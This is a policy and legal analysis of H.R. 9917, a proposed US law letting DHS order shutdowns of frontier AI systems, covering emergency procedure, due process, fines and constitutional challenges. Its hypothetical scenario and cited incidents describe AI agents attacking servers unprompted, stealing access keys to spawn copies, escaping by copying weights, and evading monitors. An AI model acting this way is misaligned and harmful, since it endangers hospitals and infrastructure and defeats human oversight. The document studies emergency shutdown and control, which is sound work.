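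Some steps have to be automatic because people respond too slowly. Scribner reports that OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". But automatic steps depend on detection, and when Anthropic tested its own monitoring, 20 of 40 simulated attacks went undetected in all ten trials and only eight were caught every time. Automation makes sense for narrow steps, such as pausing one agent, where a false alarm does little harm. A person should decide whether to cut off every customer, because a false alarm could disrupt a hospital.

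### California's full-shutdown clause

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers to build a shutdown capability before training a large model. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

SB 1047 defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the model's training and the operation of the model and all its derivatives, as long as the developer controlled them. Derivatives included exact copies and versions that someone had adjusted with extra training. H.R. 9917 mentions neither training nor derivatives, so a company might argue that an order against its main model does not cover a customer's adjusted version.

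The California bill was also better on two practical points. It required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to consider, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, so the duty applied during the shutdown and not only when officials wrote the rules. It also required companies that operated large computing clusters to be able to shut off any resources a customer was using to train or run models. H.R. 9917 puts no such duty on companies that only rent out computing power.

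SB 1047 required a developer to describe in its own safety plan when it would shut a model down, and it let the state attorney general ask a court for an injunction if the company broke the law. It did not let an official order a shutdown directly. H.R. 9917 would allow that, but the bill would be stronger if it used California's definition.

### One order, hour by hour

Suppose a developer sells a frontier model directly and through three cloud companies. The first cloud passes its customers' requests to the developer's servers. The second and third run copies of the weights in their own data centres. A hospital uses the model through the second cloud to draft discharge notes and sort patients' messages by urgency. A power utility buys access directly. It uses one agent to collect weather reports and forecast demand and another to schedule repair crews, while human operators and ordinary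 software control the grid. One night, a shipping company's agents start breaking into a payment processor's servers without being asked to.

At 2 am DHS orders the developer to suspend the shipping company's account. CISA's duty officer calls the developer's security team, which calls back on a number agreed in advance to check that the order is genuine. The engineer on duty has authority to act alone and suspends the account by 2:10. The agents on that account can no longer use the model, so they stop. But any programs they have already planted on the payment processor's servers don't need the model and keep running, so CISA also has to call the payment processor.

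At 2:40 the logs show the same attack coming from other accounts. The agents had stolen other customers' access keys and used them to start more agents. DHS widens the order, and the developer disables web browsing and code execution for everyone on its own servers. The model still answers questions, and the hospital's staff notice no change. The utility's forecasting agent can't fetch weather reports, so the operators go back to an older program that is less accurate but good enough for one night.

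Some of the new agents are running through three cloud providers. The developer's change covers the first, but the developer doesn't control the servers at the other two, so it calls their security desks at 3 am. The second provider acts within 20 minutes. The third has promised its customers uninterrupted service and wants an order that names it. DHS could issue one only if that provider earns enough from the technology to be a covered entity. Otherwise the government would have to rely on the developer's contract with the provider.

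At 4:30 am, the third cloud provider's lawyers are still reading the contract, and the agents have reached a second payment processor. DHS orders the developer to stop inference at 5 am, and the other two cloud providers agree to do the same. CISA and the developer use the half hour to call hospitals and utilities.

An allowlist won't help the hospital, because the agents may have stolen its access key too. The second cloud offers an earlier version of the model, but nobody has tested it for the same fault. So a nurse reads the messages, and doctors write their own notes. The utility loses its scheduling agent and switches to another developer's standby model, which it tested in the spring. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of backup to businesses worried about a sudden shutdown. The backup works only if the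 second developer is not also under a shutdown order.

Inference stops at 5 am, leaving some jobs unfinished. An agent that was updating the hospital's billing records has changed only half of them, and someone has to find out which ones. The more serious problem starts at 9 am, when far more messages arrive than one nurse can read. The hospital calls in extra staff and postpones routine replies. A fallback that works at night may fail during the day, so hospitals should test theirs at the busiest hour.

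In this example, a contract caused the longest delay. Congress could require developers to license their weights only to cloud companies that agree to carry out a DHS order within a fixed time. This requirement would matter more in the first hours than most improvements to the order.

### Records, notices and proof

After receiving an order, the company must preserve the model weights and telemetry (automatic records of what the system did), notify operators and users, and confirm to DHS that it has carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu explains the duty to keep records as a way to "actually learn from failures".

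Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping the agents quickly. If engineers cut the power, they lose whatever was in the servers' working memory, possibly including the agents' latest plans. A short delay to copy that data may be worthwhile if the agents have lost their network connection, but not if they are still attacking someone. Many of the records in the example belong to the cloud companies, which might routinely delete them after a few weeks. The draft sets no retention period and does not expressly require a cloud company to keep its logs when the order names only the developer.

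Notifying every user is difficult because the developer may not know who its cloud customers are. The draft therefore requires notice only "to the extent practicable". It also makes no exception for suspects. O'Brien and colleagues point out that defenders sometimes avoid alerting an attacker until they know who it is and what it wants. If a person was directing the agents, a notice would warn that person, who could then destroy evidence. DHS should be able to delay notice briefly for particular accounts without delaying it for hospitals.

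Once the company confirms that it has obeyed, DHS must verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. A later section considers whether such inspections are lawful. Anyone can check that a public service has stopped responding, but it is much harder to prove that no forgotten copy is still running, as OpenAI found in July when it overlooked one. Inspectors would need a complete list of everywhere the company had put the weights, and developers could keep such a list up to date before any emergency.

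DHS must verify a shutdown only after the company confirms it. If the company stays silent, DHS may still investigate, and the company risks daily fines, but the draft does not require anyone to check. A deadline for confirmation, perhaps 24 hours, would fix this.

The draft also has no procedure for turning a system back on. O'Brien and colleagues recommend testing a model extensively before it returns, ideally with outsiders taking part. In the example, customers would want to know who decides that the agents are safe and whether the hospital can reconnect before everyone else.

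### Training and internal use

None of the four required actions mentions training, but an order to stop inference would probably interrupt some training. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to attempt tasks, and the developer adjusts its weights according to the results. The earlier stage, in which a model learns from a large body of existing text, could presumably continue. A new model might not count as a covered system until its development had passed the bill's computing threshold.

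The draft covers internal use of a model that the company also sells, because stopping inference stops it for staff too. It can be read as either covering or excluding a model that only staff have ever used. To be a covered entity, a company must make "such technology" available to a third party, which suggests that a purely internal model falls outside the bill. But DHS could argue that a company already covered because of its commercial models must be able to stop "a covered technology", which could include an unreleased one.

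The main model in the Hugging Face breach was internal, and its agents began misbehaving during training. If the sponsors of H.R. 9917 want it to cover this incident, which they cite, the bill should expressly include development and internal use, as the FRONTIER Act would.

### Copies the company does not control

A company can carry out a shutdown order only on machines it controls, so it can't shut down copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues excluded such models from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". Lieu has conceded this gap in his bill, though the draft might still apply to a very large company that sold access to an open-weight model on its own servers. California's rule for computing clusters would have gone further by covering any model a customer ran on rented machines.

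Stolen weights create a similar problem, and the thief is also likely to hide. H.R. 9917 covers a system that gains access to its own weights without permission, but not theft by a person. The developer could still help by telling cloud companies how to recognise the stolen model.

If an American developer controls servers in Ireland, its engineers can shut them down from California, and the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models was worldwide. A foreign company that holds the weights under its own contract might refuse to shut down its copy, particularly if its government objected. The draft lets DHS investigate abroad where other law allows, but it does not specify whether an order covers foreign servers.

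*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) uses "escape" to describe how OpenAI's agents used exposed logins to enter at least four public services. As far as is publicly known, the models were still running on servers OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could end the attack by stopping inference. An order to OpenAI would not have stopped a system that had escaped by copying its weights to someone else's machines.

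Few people have worked out what to do in the second situation. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that AI safety research has concentrated on prevention, and that very little of it covers how to respond once a system is outside human control. RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, published three relevant studies in 2025.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They warned that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices, and recommended regular exercises.

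*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four such exercises. Participants played senior officials facing a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world. In every exercise, participants wanted to shut down infected machines, such as robots and vehicles, but thought the government's ability to do so was poor. They wanted ways to shut down particular systems instead of all of them, backups for critical infrastructure, and a plan written before the crisis.

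Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. The designers also wrote a global spread into the scenario, so the exercises are weak evidence that one is likely. They are better evidence that experienced people would not know whom to call or what to switch off.

The most extreme options look even worse. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three. Detonating nuclear weapons in space to create electromagnetic pulses could wreck power grids and provoke nuclear retaliation. Shutting down the global internet would disrupt essential services and probably leave some connections working. Specialised AI tools that would deprive the rogue system of computing resources or hunt it down are speculative and could themselves get out of control. Vermeer concludes that no existing tool is likely to be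 reliable against a system that has spread worldwide, and that governments should plan ahead and, above all, prevent such a spread.

That pessimism should not extend to every escape. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and thought targeted responses would probably be better when officials knew where the system was. A runaway model on a few rented servers in Ohio is manageable if the company renting them out knows what to look for and has a duty to act. Congress could create that duty by adapting California's cluster rule.

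Scribner describes a more ambitious 2024 plan from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, to put the control in the hardware, with AI chips that would run only with a valid authorisation. This could stop stolen, downloaded and escaped models. But the countries with access to AI chips would have to agree to build the mechanism into all the most advanced ones, and engineers would have to protect it against sophisticated attackers. Older chips without the mechanism would keep running.

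## Hearings, court review and penalties

The U.S. House draft of H.R. 9917 lets a developer challenge a shutdown order before DHS and in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. The model stays off in the meantime unless DHS lifts the order or the court suspends it.

### The timetable in the bill

Suppose the bill has become law and DHS orders a developer to take its main model offline at 6 pm on Monday 7 June 2027. If the company uses all the time it is allowed, the dispute runs as follows.

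| Date | Step | Is the model available? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 June, 6 pm | DHS issues the order | No |
| Wednesday 9 June, 6 pm | Last moment to ask DHS to reconsider | No |
| Monday 14 June, 6 pm | DHS's deadline to answer; silence counts as refusal | Only if DHS relents |
| Friday 6 August | Last day to ask the D.C. Circuit for review | Only if DHS relents |
| Probably some time in 2028 | The court rules, at its ordinary pace | Depends on the ruling |

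The draft does not require the company to go to DHS first, so it could file in court on the Monday night. If it does ask DHS to reconsider, it will probably have to wait for the answer before suing, because the D.C. Circuit generally treats a case as premature while the same company's request is pending at the agency.

The company could also ask the court for a stay, which would suspend the order during the case. Under the draft, a petition to DHS does not suspend the order, but the draft does not limit the court's power to do so. Judges consider whether the company is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm, and how a stay would affect other people. A company will struggle on the last point if the government alleges that the company's agents are attacking hospitals.

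The court can rule on a stay within days, but a full decision takes much longer. When TikTok challenged the 2024 law that required its Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, the D.C. Circuit took seven months to rule, even on an expedited schedule. A developer could therefore win its case after it had replaced the model.

The draft also sets no end date for an order and does not require the Secretary to renew it or explain why it is still necessary. The Secretary must send Congress a report "upon" an order, which suggests promptness but sets no deadline. The draft does not specify how sure the Secretary must be that a covered incident has occurred. A court would therefore apply the Administrative Procedure Act's lenient test and uphold the finding if it had reasonable support in the record, even if the judges would have decided differently.

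Nothing requires DHS to put the order in writing or give reasons, so the company may have to rebut the case against it within 48 hours without being told what that case is.

### Customers have no route

Only the company that receives the order may ask DHS to reconsider it or ask the D.C. Circuit to review it. A hospital that loses access to the model could try suing in a district court, as Legion LegalTech did over the June order, but two Supreme Court decisions would hurt its case.

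In *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), the Supreme Court held that consumers could not challenge federal milk-price orders, because Congress had given that right to milk handlers, not consumers. DHS would make the same argument about a developer's customers. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Court held that residents had no constitutional right to a hearing before the government cut off their nursing home's funding, because the cutoff affected them only indirectly.

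Customers therefore need Congress to give them a right to object. Letting every user of a popular model sue would be unworkable, but the law could let hospitals, utilities and similar customers ask DHS for an exemption and submit evidence to the court reviewing the order.

### When officials may act first and hold a hearing later

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's or company's property without due process of law. Courts usually decide how much process is due by applying the three-factor test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. Wakeman (2014), in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS*, lists the factors: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and the probable value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards.

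In *Eldridge*, the Supreme Court let the government stop a man's benefits before a full hearing, partly because he could recover the missed payments if he won later. By contrast, a court that sets aside a shutdown order can let the developer's model return, but it can't bring back lost sales or customers who have moved to a competitor. The risk of a mistake is also high in the first hours, when officials may have only a partial log or another company's report.

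The government's competing interest is in stopping an attack at once, which will usually outweigh everything else when DHS issues the order. That interest is a weaker reason to deny a hearing a week later, because the model can stay off while officials present their evidence. The same balance therefore supports letting DHS issue the order without a prior hearing but requiring one soon afterwards.

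Courts have long allowed the government to act first and hold a hearing later when public safety is at stake. In 1908 the Supreme Court upheld Chicago's power to seize and destroy spoiled food before any hearing. The closest case to an AI shutdown is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), in which the Court considered a federal power to close coal mines immediately. The Secretary of the Interior had to order a closure when an inspection found a violation that endangered the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. The operator could then ask for temporary relief, and the Secretary had to answer within five days.

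A district judge blocked the closure orders. Inspectors had issued three orders against one company, which lost a good deal of money, and reviewers later overturned all three. The judge thought the law left too much to inspectors' subjective judgement and that the Secretary should have to answer within 24 hours.

The Supreme Court disagreed on both points. It considered the law's definition of danger "specific enough to control governmental action" because the definition depended on whether a rational person would stay exposed to the danger for as long as a repair would take. The justices treated the overturned orders as evidence that the review process worked. They also saw no proof that five days was an unreasonable time for the department to answer, or that it could answer faster.

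H.R. 9917 has the same five-day limit, and DHS's lawyers would cite *Hodel*. But the mining law had safeguards that the bill lacks, some of them in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section on surface mining.

| | Mining law | H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for an order | Imminent danger to the public or significant environmental harm, found after an inspection | A covered incident, which in three of its four forms requires no harm or danger |
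| Form of the order | Written, signed and reasonably specific | No requirement |
| Answer to the company | Within five days | Within five days, but silence counts as refusal |
| Hearing inside the department | Yes, with evidence, after the order | None |
| End date | 30 days, unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the mine | None |
| Court review | Yes | Yes |

The lack of a hearing is probably the most serious of these differences. In *Hodel*, the court relied on the "prompt and adequate" hearings that mine operators received after a closure. Two years earlier, in *Barry v. Barchi*, it had ruled on New York's 15-day suspension of a racehorse trainer whose horse failed a drug test. It held that the state could suspend him without a prior hearing but violated due process by not guaranteeing a prompt one afterwards. Under H.R. 9917, the company petitions the same official who issued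 the order. It then goes to an appeals court, which reads the record and hears lawyers but doesn't question witnesses.

The government can reasonably reply that the meaning of "prompt" can be flexible, since in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) the Supreme Court allowed regulators up to 90 days to decide whether a suspended bank official could return to work. But a grand jury had already indicted that official, which gave some independent assurance that the suspension was justified, whereas no independent body checks the facts before DHS issues a shutdown order.

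A court would probably uphold the bill as a whole, since *Hodel* shows that the justices are reluctant to strike down such a power before they see how officials use it. But a court could still strike down an individual order. If DHS shut down a model because a coding agent had left one deleted file out of a log, the company could argue that no emergency justified skipping the hearing.

The silence rule in H.R. 9917 is less harmful than it looks because it stops DHS from trapping a company in an endless review, but it is still a poor rule because it lets DHS refuse a petition that nobody has read. A federal court in Virginia gave a mining operator similar protection when the Interior Department missed its five-day deadline, holding that the operator no longer had to pursue its complaint inside the department, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Mullins Coal Co. v. Clark* (1985).

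### Access to the evidence

A hearing is of little use to a company that doesn't know what it is accused of. The leading case on this point is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), decided by the D.C. Circuit, which would also review orders under H.R. 9917. In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, in and around restricted Navy training airspace. That July the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases, ordered Ralls to stop construction. In September President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects.

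Ralls had answered questions and given officials a presentation, but nobody had told it what the danger was or shown it any evidence. The court held that this violated due process. The government had to tell the company what action it was taking, share the unclassified evidence it relied on and let the company respond. The court required this even though it was unsure whether a response would have changed the President's mind. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the President's decision itself, but as Wakeman explains, the judges did not apply that bar to a constitutional complaint about the procedure.

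The ruling depended on Ralls having already completed its purchase, which gave it property to protect. A developer with a model in service and contracts to supply it is in a similar position. The case therefore suggests that DHS must disclose its unclassified evidence even though H.R. 9917 does not mention disclosure.

It is less clear how soon DHS would have to disclose the evidence. The court wanted Ralls to see the evidence before the President's final order, but the committee had already stopped construction, so the government could wait. Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014) notes that the court left Ralls's other claims, including its challenge to the committee's order, for the district court. DHS could reasonably argue that an overnight shutdown resembles the committee's temporary order, and that the evidence may follow within a few days.

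Ralls gained access to information but did not get its wind farms back. In November 2014, more than two years after the President's order, a district judge ordered the committee to hand over its unclassified evidence and findings, let Ralls reply in writing, and then send the President an updated recommendation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. The government then claimed executive privilege over parts of only two documents, as Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* reports. It could presumably have shown Ralls most of the file at the start.

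The D.C. Circuit does not require the government to disclose classified evidence to the company, though judges can read it in private. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the court upheld the revocation of two foreign pilots' licences based on a security assessment they could not fully see, relying partly on its own private review. Private review protects a company against an order with no evidence behind it, but only weakly against a technical mistake. A judge reading a secret report about an AI agent may miss an innocent explanation for the logs that the company's engineers would see immediately.

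Congress could require DHS to give the company an unclassified summary of the evidence and let lawyers and engineers with security clearances read the classified parts. Much of the evidence in an AI emergency will not be classified anyway. It may be the company's own logs, or a jailbreak that the company has to see in order to fix.

### How far judges would defer to DHS

A judge who has the evidence must still decide how much weight to give DHS's view of it. Under *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what the law means, including what counts as an unintended "goal".

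Courts still defer to agencies on facts after the decision. If DHS found that an agent had copied passwords, the court would ask whether the record reasonably supports that finding. DHS would get even more latitude when predicting what the agent will do next. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science.

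Whether a full shutdown is "proportionate" falls between these questions. *Loper Bright* recognised that Congress sometimes uses flexible words such as "appropriate" to leave an agency some discretion, and DHS would argue that "proportionate" is one of them. If the court agreed, it would ask only whether DHS's choice was within reasonable bounds and whether DHS had explained it. A developer that wanted DHS to suspend three accounts instead of the whole service would then find it hard to win.

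Courts defer to an agency's predictions on the assumption that it has the relevant expertise, so CISA's lack of specialists could weaken DHS's position. A written opinion from CAISI would help. An unexplained order would be quick to issue but difficult to defend, because courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, not by arguments its lawyers develop later.

### Fines that the largest companies could afford

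The Secretary may fine a company up to $2 million for each day it violates the law, or up to $20 million for each day it violates the subsection on emergency orders. In setting the amount, the Secretary must consider factors such as the gravity of the violation, the company's culpability, its good-faith efforts and whether it reported itself. The higher limit could apply not only to a company that refuses to shut down a system, but also to one that fails to preserve its logs, notify its users or confirm that it obeyed the order, because those duties are in the same subsection.

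DHS must give the company notice and a chance for a hearing before imposing any fine. The company would not get a hearing over a shutdown, even though a shutdown could cost it many times as much as a $2 million fine.

The smallest company covered by the bill earns $500 million a year from covered technology, or about $1.4 million a day. The maximum fine of $20 million is more than 14 times that daily amount. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, which is about $55 million a day. The maximum fine is little more than a third of that daily revenue, and the share is presumably smaller now because the figure is nearly a year old. Any company that would lose more than $7.3 billion a year in revenue by obeying would lose more each day than the maximum fine.

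A company's revenue overstates its incentive to disobey, because stopping inference saves some of the cost of running the model, and a company that openly defied DHS during an attack would lose customers and risk lawsuits. Penalties could also reach $1.2 billion after 60 days of defiance. Still, a fixed maximum punishes the smallest covered company far more than the largest. Congress could instead set the maximum as a share of the company's revenue, as the European Union does.

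A bigger loophole is the clause that excuses a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. If a software fault makes the off switch fail during an attack, the company could argue that it avoids a violation by repairing the switch within a month. Thirty days is reasonable for fixing a faulty reporting form, but Congress should exclude failures to carry out an emergency order from this grace period.

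### The right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in the kinds of civil cases that courts of law traditionally heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not impose fines for securities fraud through its own hearings. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the type of remedy mattered most, because fines are meant to punish and cases seeking them therefore fall within that traditional group. An exception for "public rights" covers areas such as immigration and public benefits, but the Court warned against expanding it.

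Fines under H.R. 9917 closely resemble the SEC's because DHS would hold the hearing, find the facts and set the amount. DHS's best defense is *Atlas Roofing* (1977), in which the Supreme Court allowed workplace safety fines without a jury because Congress had created a duty that did not exist in common law. A duty to switch off an AI system is also new, but the Court read *Atlas Roofing* narrowly in *Jarkesy*, and a company would argue that its alleged breach resembles negligence, which juries have long decided.

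The U.S. Supreme Court has since given Congress a safer model. *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), decided eight to one on 4 June, upheld the way the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fines phone companies. The FCC had assessed about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon over their handling of customers' location data. The court held that these orders did not need a jury because they did not oblige anyone to pay. The FCC can't seize a company's assets, charge interest or hold an unpaid fine against it in other proceedings. To collect a fine, the Justice Department must sue and prove the whole case again, to a jury if the company wants one. By contrast, the SEC could enforce its fines at once, for example by garnishing wages.

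As drafted, the fines are vulnerable to challenge because H.R. 9917 has no clause that requires a new trial before the government collects. General debt-collection law might also let DHS deduct an unpaid fine from money the government owes the company, which would make the fine more like the SEC's. DHS could point out that the FCC's statute also lets officials "assess" fines, and that the court did not treat the word as creating a duty to pay. But another section of the FCC's statute guaranteed a trial.

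A simple fix would be for Congress to let the government collect a fine only through a lawsuit in which the company can demand a jury and the court considers the facts and law afresh. The Congressional Research Service suggests also ruling out interest and penalties for non-payment until the case ends. Alternatively, Congress could let the company choose between a DHS hearing and a federal court.

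Either change would delay the fines, and a fine imposed years later will not stop an agent that is running now. A more useful clause lets DHS refer an actual or imminent violation to the Attorney General, who can ask a district judge to order the company to comply. The judge can issue this order without a jury and enforce it with escalating fines for contempt.

Two courts might then consider the same shutdown. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that district courts hearing enforcement cases generally need not accept an agency's reading of the law unless Congress provides otherwise. A company could therefore argue before a district judge that no covered incident had occurred, while the D.C. Circuit considered the same argument. Congress should send both disputes to one court.

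### The cheapest repairs

A few sentences in the statute would fix most of the problems with the procedure. The mining law already has wording that could be used to require written reasons. DHS could give the first order by phone, but within 24 hours it should send the company the unclassified evidence and a signed document that identifies the incident, the part of the service affected and the steps that would allow the model back online. The company's 48 hours to ask for reconsideration should start when it receives both.

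The first order could expire after seven days unless a judge extends it, for at most 30 days at a time. DHS might need only reasonable grounds for the first order, but to extend it, DHS should have to show that a serious danger more likely than not still exists. Federal judges already work under a similar limit. A temporary restraining order that a judge issues without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days, and the person it restrains can ask to end it on two days' notice.

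The main risk of an expiry date is that a dangerous model could return because DHS missed a deadline or the judge needed more time. The law could keep an order in force for a few extra days after DHS applies to extend it. It should also bar DHS from issuing a new order on the same evidence to avoid the judge. A company might still be able to continue its lawsuit after an order expires if the order is likely to recur, because the D.C. Circuit's rule of thumb, repeated in *Ralls*, is that an action lasting less than two years is too short to litigate fully.

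A district judge in Washington should hold the hearing within 72 hours of the company's request, and the D.C. Circuit should hear any appeal. District judges can question engineers under oath, which matters when the dispute is about what an agent did. The June order against Anthropic came without any hearing. Under these rules, Commerce would have had to defend its evidence before a judge by 19 June, a week before it let the first customers back.

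## Free speech, property and the limits of delegated power

A company that has had a fair hearing can still make five arguments that the Constitution forbids the order or something officials did under it. None is likely to invalidate H.R. 9917 as a whole, but several could defeat a particular order, inspection or rule. The table ranks them from most to least likely to win a case. The right-hand column contains predictions, because no court appears to have ruled on a compulsory shutdown of an AI model.

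| Objection | What the courts have settled | What would probably happen |
|---|---|---|
| No statute | The President needs authority from a statute or the Constitution | It defeats most shutdowns ordered without a law, but not orders under the bill |
| Searches | A business can usually demand independent review before it must admit inspectors | It defeats a forced routine inspection, but the shutdown stands |
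| Speech | Officials may not silence speech because they dislike its message | It defeats an order over a model's opinions, but does not protect runaway agents |
| Delegation | Congress must give an agency a guiding principle, and very large powers need clear wording | It defeats an extreme rewriting of the bill's definitions, but not the emergency power |
| Property | A temporary ban does not automatically require compensation | It wins nothing for a short shutdown |

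### Ordering a shutdown without a statute

If Congress passes nothing and AI agents start attacking hospitals, the President might rely on the authority of his office alone to order their developer to stop. President Truman claimed similar authority in April 1952, during the Korean War, when a strike was about to halt steel production. He ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Less than two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither a statute nor the Constitution allowed the seizure.

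Courts now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. If Congress has been silent, the result depends on the circumstances, and Jackson called this a "zone of twilight". Truman lost partly because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes.

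Congress has made no such decision about AI. One senator's objection stopped Kennedy's bill, and H.R. 9917 is still in committee. The President's best argument would be that he may repel an attack on the country without waiting for Congress. The Supreme Court accepted that argument in the *Prize Cases* (1863), when it upheld Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports. It could work here if a foreign military were directing the agents. If they had escaped from a test at a company in San Francisco, the President would be much closer to Truman's position, facing a real emergency in a domestic industry with no law authorizing him to act.

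Officials would more likely stretch an existing statute, but courts can block that too. In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA, the main sanctions law, to prohibit dealings with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Federal courts blocked the prohibitions before they took effect because the act did not authorize them, according to the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

H.R. 9917 would put a DHS order in Jackson's strongest category. It might also weaken orders made outside the bill, since a president who shut down a model for some other reason would go beyond the list of incidents Congress chose. But the bill has no clause making its procedure exclusive, so the government could answer that Congress left the president's other powers alone. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would give a company a much better *Youngstown* argument, at least where the official's reason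 was catastrophic risk.

### Inspecting a company's premises

DHS may inspect a company's premises or examine its telemetry to check that it has obeyed an order. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of business premises and records as well as homes.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a city ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Court struck the ordinance down five to four because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment for refusing. *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) is more relevant to on-site inspections. The Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter the private parts of a business if the owner objects.

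The government could cite an exception for closely regulated industries, whose owners know to expect inspectors. But the majority in *Patel* counted only four such industries in the Court's past cases: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. It refused to add hotels, which cities have licensed for generations. Frontier AI, which has no federal licensing system, would be a weak candidate for the exception. Even for mining, the Court accepted inspections without a warrant partly because the statute fixed how often inspectors would come and which standards they would check. H.R. 9917 doesn't limit the time, place or scope of an inspection.

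Officials may also enter without a warrant in an emergency. That exception is hard to apply to the inspection under H.R. 9917, which happens after the company reports that the system is off. If DHS had evidence that a hidden copy was still attacking someone, its inspectors could probably enter at once, but a routine check of the company's report could wait a few hours for a judge to issue a warrant.

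A court would probably read the clause narrowly instead of striking it down. The U.S. House draft does not authorise warrantless entry, and it gives DHS the duty to verify but does not expressly require the company to let officials in. DHS could subpoena records, since a company can normally contest a subpoena in court before complying. To enter, it could seek an administrative warrant, which requires reasonable inspection standards but no suspicion of a crime. Congress could write these steps into the bill, with an exception for cases where delay would endanger people.

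Telemetry also raises a privacy problem because it may include customers' conversations with the model. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a customer's location history from a phone company, even though the records belong to the company. Courts have not settled whether the same protection covers chat logs in a safety audit. DHS could avoid much of the dispute by checking server activity first and opening conversations only if it had to.

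### Is there any speech to protect?

The First Amendment matters only if a shutdown restricts someone's speech. A developer could argue that it does, based on its code, the model's answers or its users' access, but these arguments are not equally strong.

Federal appeals courts have treated computer code as speech since about 2000, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), one upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the government may regulate what code does when a computer runs it. H.R. 9917 leaves a developer free to publish its code and argue about it. A shutdown order stops servers from running the model, so the claim that it restricts code as speech is probably the weakest.

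Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had used the company's chatbot, Judge Anne Conway said in May 2025 that she was "not prepared" to treat chatbot output as speech "at this stage". She did let the company assert its users' right to receive that output, according to the Associated Press report *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, carried by AM 590 The Answer. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page from the free speech group FIRE, says the company asked for permission to appeal immediately, a request FIRE supported. The case then settled. In July 2026 Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found that courts had still given no definitive guidance. A suit over ChatGPT's alleged help to a university gunman was then at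 an early stage.

Other recent rulings come close to the question without answering it:

- In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by Google's AI, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. Defamation law deals with statements, so a company that is liable for its AI's statements has a better argument that they are speech.
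- In August a federal court in San Jose declined to block a California law on social media feeds. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises the court for protecting a platform's decision to block a post but not its decision to recommend one. On that reasoning, an answer that software generates for one user might get little protection.
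- In September a federal judge ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's law on AI deepfakes in elections, according to Hansen, in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. That case concerned people using AI to make political messages, which is easier to recognise as speech than a chatbot's own reply.

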